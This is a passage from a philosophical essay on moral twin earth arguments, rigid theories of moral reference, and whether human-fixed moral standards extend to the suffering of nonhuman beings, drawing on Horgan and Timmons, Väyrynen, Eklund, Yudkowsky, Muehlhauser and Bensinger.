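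Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it explains away a real disagreement by tying a word too closely to one group's use of it. They were attacking Richard Boyd and David Brink, who thought "good" refers to a natural property that regulates how humans use the word. In *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth*, Holland (2001) turned the argument against theories like Lewis's. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that Holland's version works only if its target ties value directly to our responses.

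The fifth step doesn't beg the question. Even before they have a theory of reference, most people have the impression that the human and the Martian disagree, which gives them an independent reason to accept the step. A rigid theorist who replied only that the two words are about different things would be begging the question herself. She needs to explain why the exchange looks so much like a disagreement.

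The pebble story and the Martian story have the same structure, yet readers are likely to react to them differently. It seems natural to say that the Martians have a rival view of what is right, but strange to say this of the pebble-sorters. Both have a word that guides their choices, so having such a word can't explain the difference. But the Martians share a subject with us, since they also care about killing, lying and helping. If a shared subject is what matters, disagreement between species is a matter of degree, and it diminishes as the other species' concerns get closer to those of the pebble-sorters. The visitors keep agreements and look after their injured, so they are much more like the Martians.

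The same problem can arise among humans. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of his dispute with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it morally wrong for governments to spend money on welfare. Both were careful philosophers who had thought the matter through. If further reflection would never have led them to agree, a theory that ties each man's moral words to his own ideal standard implies that they weren't disagreeing. The theorist can insist that they would eventually have agreed, but Horgan and Timmons think this reply is desperate.

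### Replies to the argument

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Boyd by pointing to a condition that critics often overlook. For Boyd, "good" refers to goodness only if its users can learn more about goodness over time by reasoning. If the humans and the Martians keep reasoning and their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property, and their earlier disagreement was genuine. If their views never converge, although nobody is biased, at least one side must have started from beliefs or methods that lead away from the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that it's then unclear whether both sides were talking about goodness.

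This reply is persuasive about pebble-sorters but less so about Putnam and Nozick, who seem to disagree regardless of whether they would ever converge. Lewis also can't easily use it, because it assumes there is a truth about goodness that one side has got wrong. On Lewis's theory, each species is right about what its own word refers to, so neither is mistaken.

Another reply is that people can disagree while using a word in different senses. Väyrynen notes that David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have defended this possibility. Two judges arguing about whether a 60-page story is a novel may mean slightly different things by "novel", but if a prize is at stake, they have a real dispute about which books should be eligible. Similarly, the human and the Martian might be arguing about what to do about the six people, even though the word each uses refers to something different. This gives the rigid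 theorist the explanation she needed, but it also seems to apply to the hospital. If it does, the human and the pebble-sorter have a dispute after all, though not about any fact in the table.

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what we should say about such disputes. Suppose the human and the Martian agree that killing the one is right in the human sense but not in the Martian sense. It seems they can still ask whose concept one ought to use. But "ought" is a moral word too. Perhaps we ought to use the human concept in the human sense of "ought", and the Martian concept in the Martian sense. If so, they have no neutral word for asking which concept to use.

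Yudkowsky would answer that there is nothing further to ask. In his view, anyone who wonders whether it is really better to save lives than to make paperclips must have some standard in mind for "really better", and can apply it once she says what it is. Eklund takes the further question more seriously and considers the idea that a word's role in deciding what to do settles what it refers to. Any two words with the role of "right" would then refer to the same thing, and the pebble-sorters would have a false theory of rightness. But it's hard to see how the role alone could pick out one property. Horgan and Timmons make a similar point about truisms, such as that we ought not to do what is wrong. Humans, Martians and pebble-sorters could all accept that truism, but none of them could use it to work out which acts are wrong.

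### What fixes a standard and what it covers

Even if human attitudes fix what "good" refers to, it doesn't follow that only humans matter. French scientists first defined the metre by the size of the Earth, but we can still measure Jupiter in metres. A moral standard can likewise originate with humans and still apply to everything.

| | Suffering is bad, whoever suffers | Humans count for more than anyone else |
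|---|---|---|
| Human attitudes fix the standard | On reflection, humans would object to suffering wherever it occurs. | On reflection, humans would put their own species first. |
| Human attitudes don't fix it | Suffering is bad whatever anyone would think of it. | God gave humans a special importance. |

The standard in the top left applies to all species, although humans fix it. Because the reference is rigid, the standard also wouldn't change if human attitudes did. The visitors' burns were bad before the visitors met us, and would have been bad if humans had never existed or had evolved to enjoy the sight of burns. On this view, a burn is bad because it hurts, and human attitudes only explain why our word "bad" refers to things like that.

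Someone could overlook this distinction and argue against the visitors as follows.

1. "Matters morally" refers to what humans would value for its own sake on reflection.
2. On reflection, humans would value only humans in this way.
3. So the visitors don't matter morally.

The first premise is disputed, but it implies nothing about the visitors on its own. Any conclusion about them depends on the second premise, which is a claim about human psychology, so a doubter can ask for evidence of it. Many people already object to cruelty to dogs for the dogs' sake, which is some evidence against it. Lewis's ideal conditions would probably produce more evidence against it, because someone who vividly imagined a visitor's burn would find it hard not to want it to stop. If she defended the second premise by saying that only humans are worth valuing, she would be begging the question.

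### If what we value is something very like us

However, we can imagine a visitor's pain only by starting from our own, and what we care about in our pain may be something that few other minds have.

Muehlhauser (2017) wrote the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* to help a grant-making organization decide which animals deserve moral concern. He says his moral judgements are about what he would value if he were better informed, not about objective moral facts. If a fish is not conscious, he isn't sure that he cares whether it gets what it wants, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins. But if it is conscious in a certain way, he probably cares about its pain for the same reason he cares about a human's. He speaks only for his own values and tells readers with different values to draw their own conclusions.

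Muehlhauser's standard doesn't mention humans, but he warns that our initial reactions may depend on whether an animal looks like us. When he watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw, the crab looked nonchalant to him, and he first thought it couldn't be conscious, or it would be writhing. But a crab in agony may not writhe. Few people would defend a rule that only things with human-like faces or movements matter, so reflection should remove at least this narrowness.

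In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Bensinger worries about a narrowness that reflection might not remove. He suspects that consciousness is a complicated and peculiar mechanism, connected to many other things in the human brain, and that simpler versions might do something quite different. He finds a little evidence for this in dreams. People often report frightening dreams, but he had never heard of anyone remembering severe pain in one, even after dreaming of an injury. If pain disappears when a human brain is in a slightly unusual state, it could easily be missing from brains that differ much more from ours.

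Dreams are weak evidence that pain is fragile. One reply to Bensinger cites research that found pain in about 1 per cent of healthy people's dreams, and more often in the dreams of patients who were in severe pain when they slept. Another suggests that a sleeping brain still has to regulate the body, so it doesn't invent bodily signals as it invents sights and sounds. That would explain why painful dreams are rare even if pain isn't fragile. But Bensinger's general worry remains. The principle "Suffering is bad, whoever suffers" doesn't mention a species, but if "suffering" refers to a state that depends on details of the human brain, the principle covers only humans and perhaps a few of our relatives. It would then not cover the visitors' burns, however much the visitors minded them.

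Someone replied to Bensinger by imagining a person who loves piston steam engines but has no interest in any other engine. Such a person isn't making a mistake, but we would expect most people who like piston engines to take some interest in turbines. Suppose we learned that the visitors lack our kind of pain but have another state that makes them cry out, ruins their days and is a frequent subject of their poems. Many of us would probably care about that state too, once we understood it. On the rigid view, whether the state is bad depends on whether we would care about it. The question of whether we would care may have an answer even if, as Papineau thinks, the question of whether the state is pain does not.

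We may also value some things that involve no experience. Bensinger argues that if you can value a stranger's happiness without ever feeling it or hearing of it, it becomes harder to say why you couldn't value something unconscious, such as beauty, for itself. So a moral standard set by what humans value could be narrower than Singer's in some respects and wider in others.

### Realists, and the visitors' own word

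Horgan and Timmons define moral realism as the view that moral facts exist and are largely independent of human attitudes, agreements and conventions. Boyd and Brink are realists in this sense, although they think human usage determines which facts moral words refer to. Other realists deny that human usage determines even this. Both kinds of realist agree that we could be wrong about what is good, but the second kind can add that a whole species might be wrong even after perfect reflection.

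The difference matters if Bensinger's worry is correct. Suppose that humans, after imagining everything as vividly as possible, would care only about pain that depends on the quirks of human brains. A rigid theorist would have to conclude that the visitors' burns aren't bad, while a realist of the second kind could say that they are bad and that humans had failed to see it. The realist's answer seems better, but it is hard to know how we could find out that it was true, since our own reflection is our only method.

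The pebble-sorters are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, so they start building one without telling it which heaps to make. Yudkowsky is mocking people who expect every intelligent mind to discover human morality. His parable counts against the argument that humans must be tracking moral facts because they are intelligent and agree with one another, since the pebble-sorters are also intelligent and agree about heaps of 91. It doesn't refute realism, because a realist can hold that there are moral facts which some intelligent beings never notice or never care about.

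The rigid view does fairly well on the substitution test. A visitor can say that its word for "good" refers to what visitors would value, and a human can say that ours refers to what humans would value. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. Under Lewis's theory of pain, by contrast, a human and a Martian gave conflicting answers to the same question about a madman.

On the rigid view, "right" refers to what humans actually value, so a human speaks truly when she says that a nonhuman visitor ought not to dissect her. But the visitor can agree and dissect her anyway, just as someone can agree that etiquette requires answering a letter in a certain way and not care. Kant wanted a moral law that would give such a visitor a reason to stop, and the rigid view doesn't supply one. The human can truly reply that her values are the right ones, but the visitor can say the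 same of its own values, just as truly, in its own language. Her reply therefore doesn't support human values over the visitor's. She can use it to explain what she means by "right", but offering it as a reason why human values should prevail would beg the question.

She would have more to offer if the visitors, on reflection, also objected to suffering wherever it occurred. Each species would then have fixed the meaning of its moral word independently, from its own case, and the same burns would count as wrong under both words.
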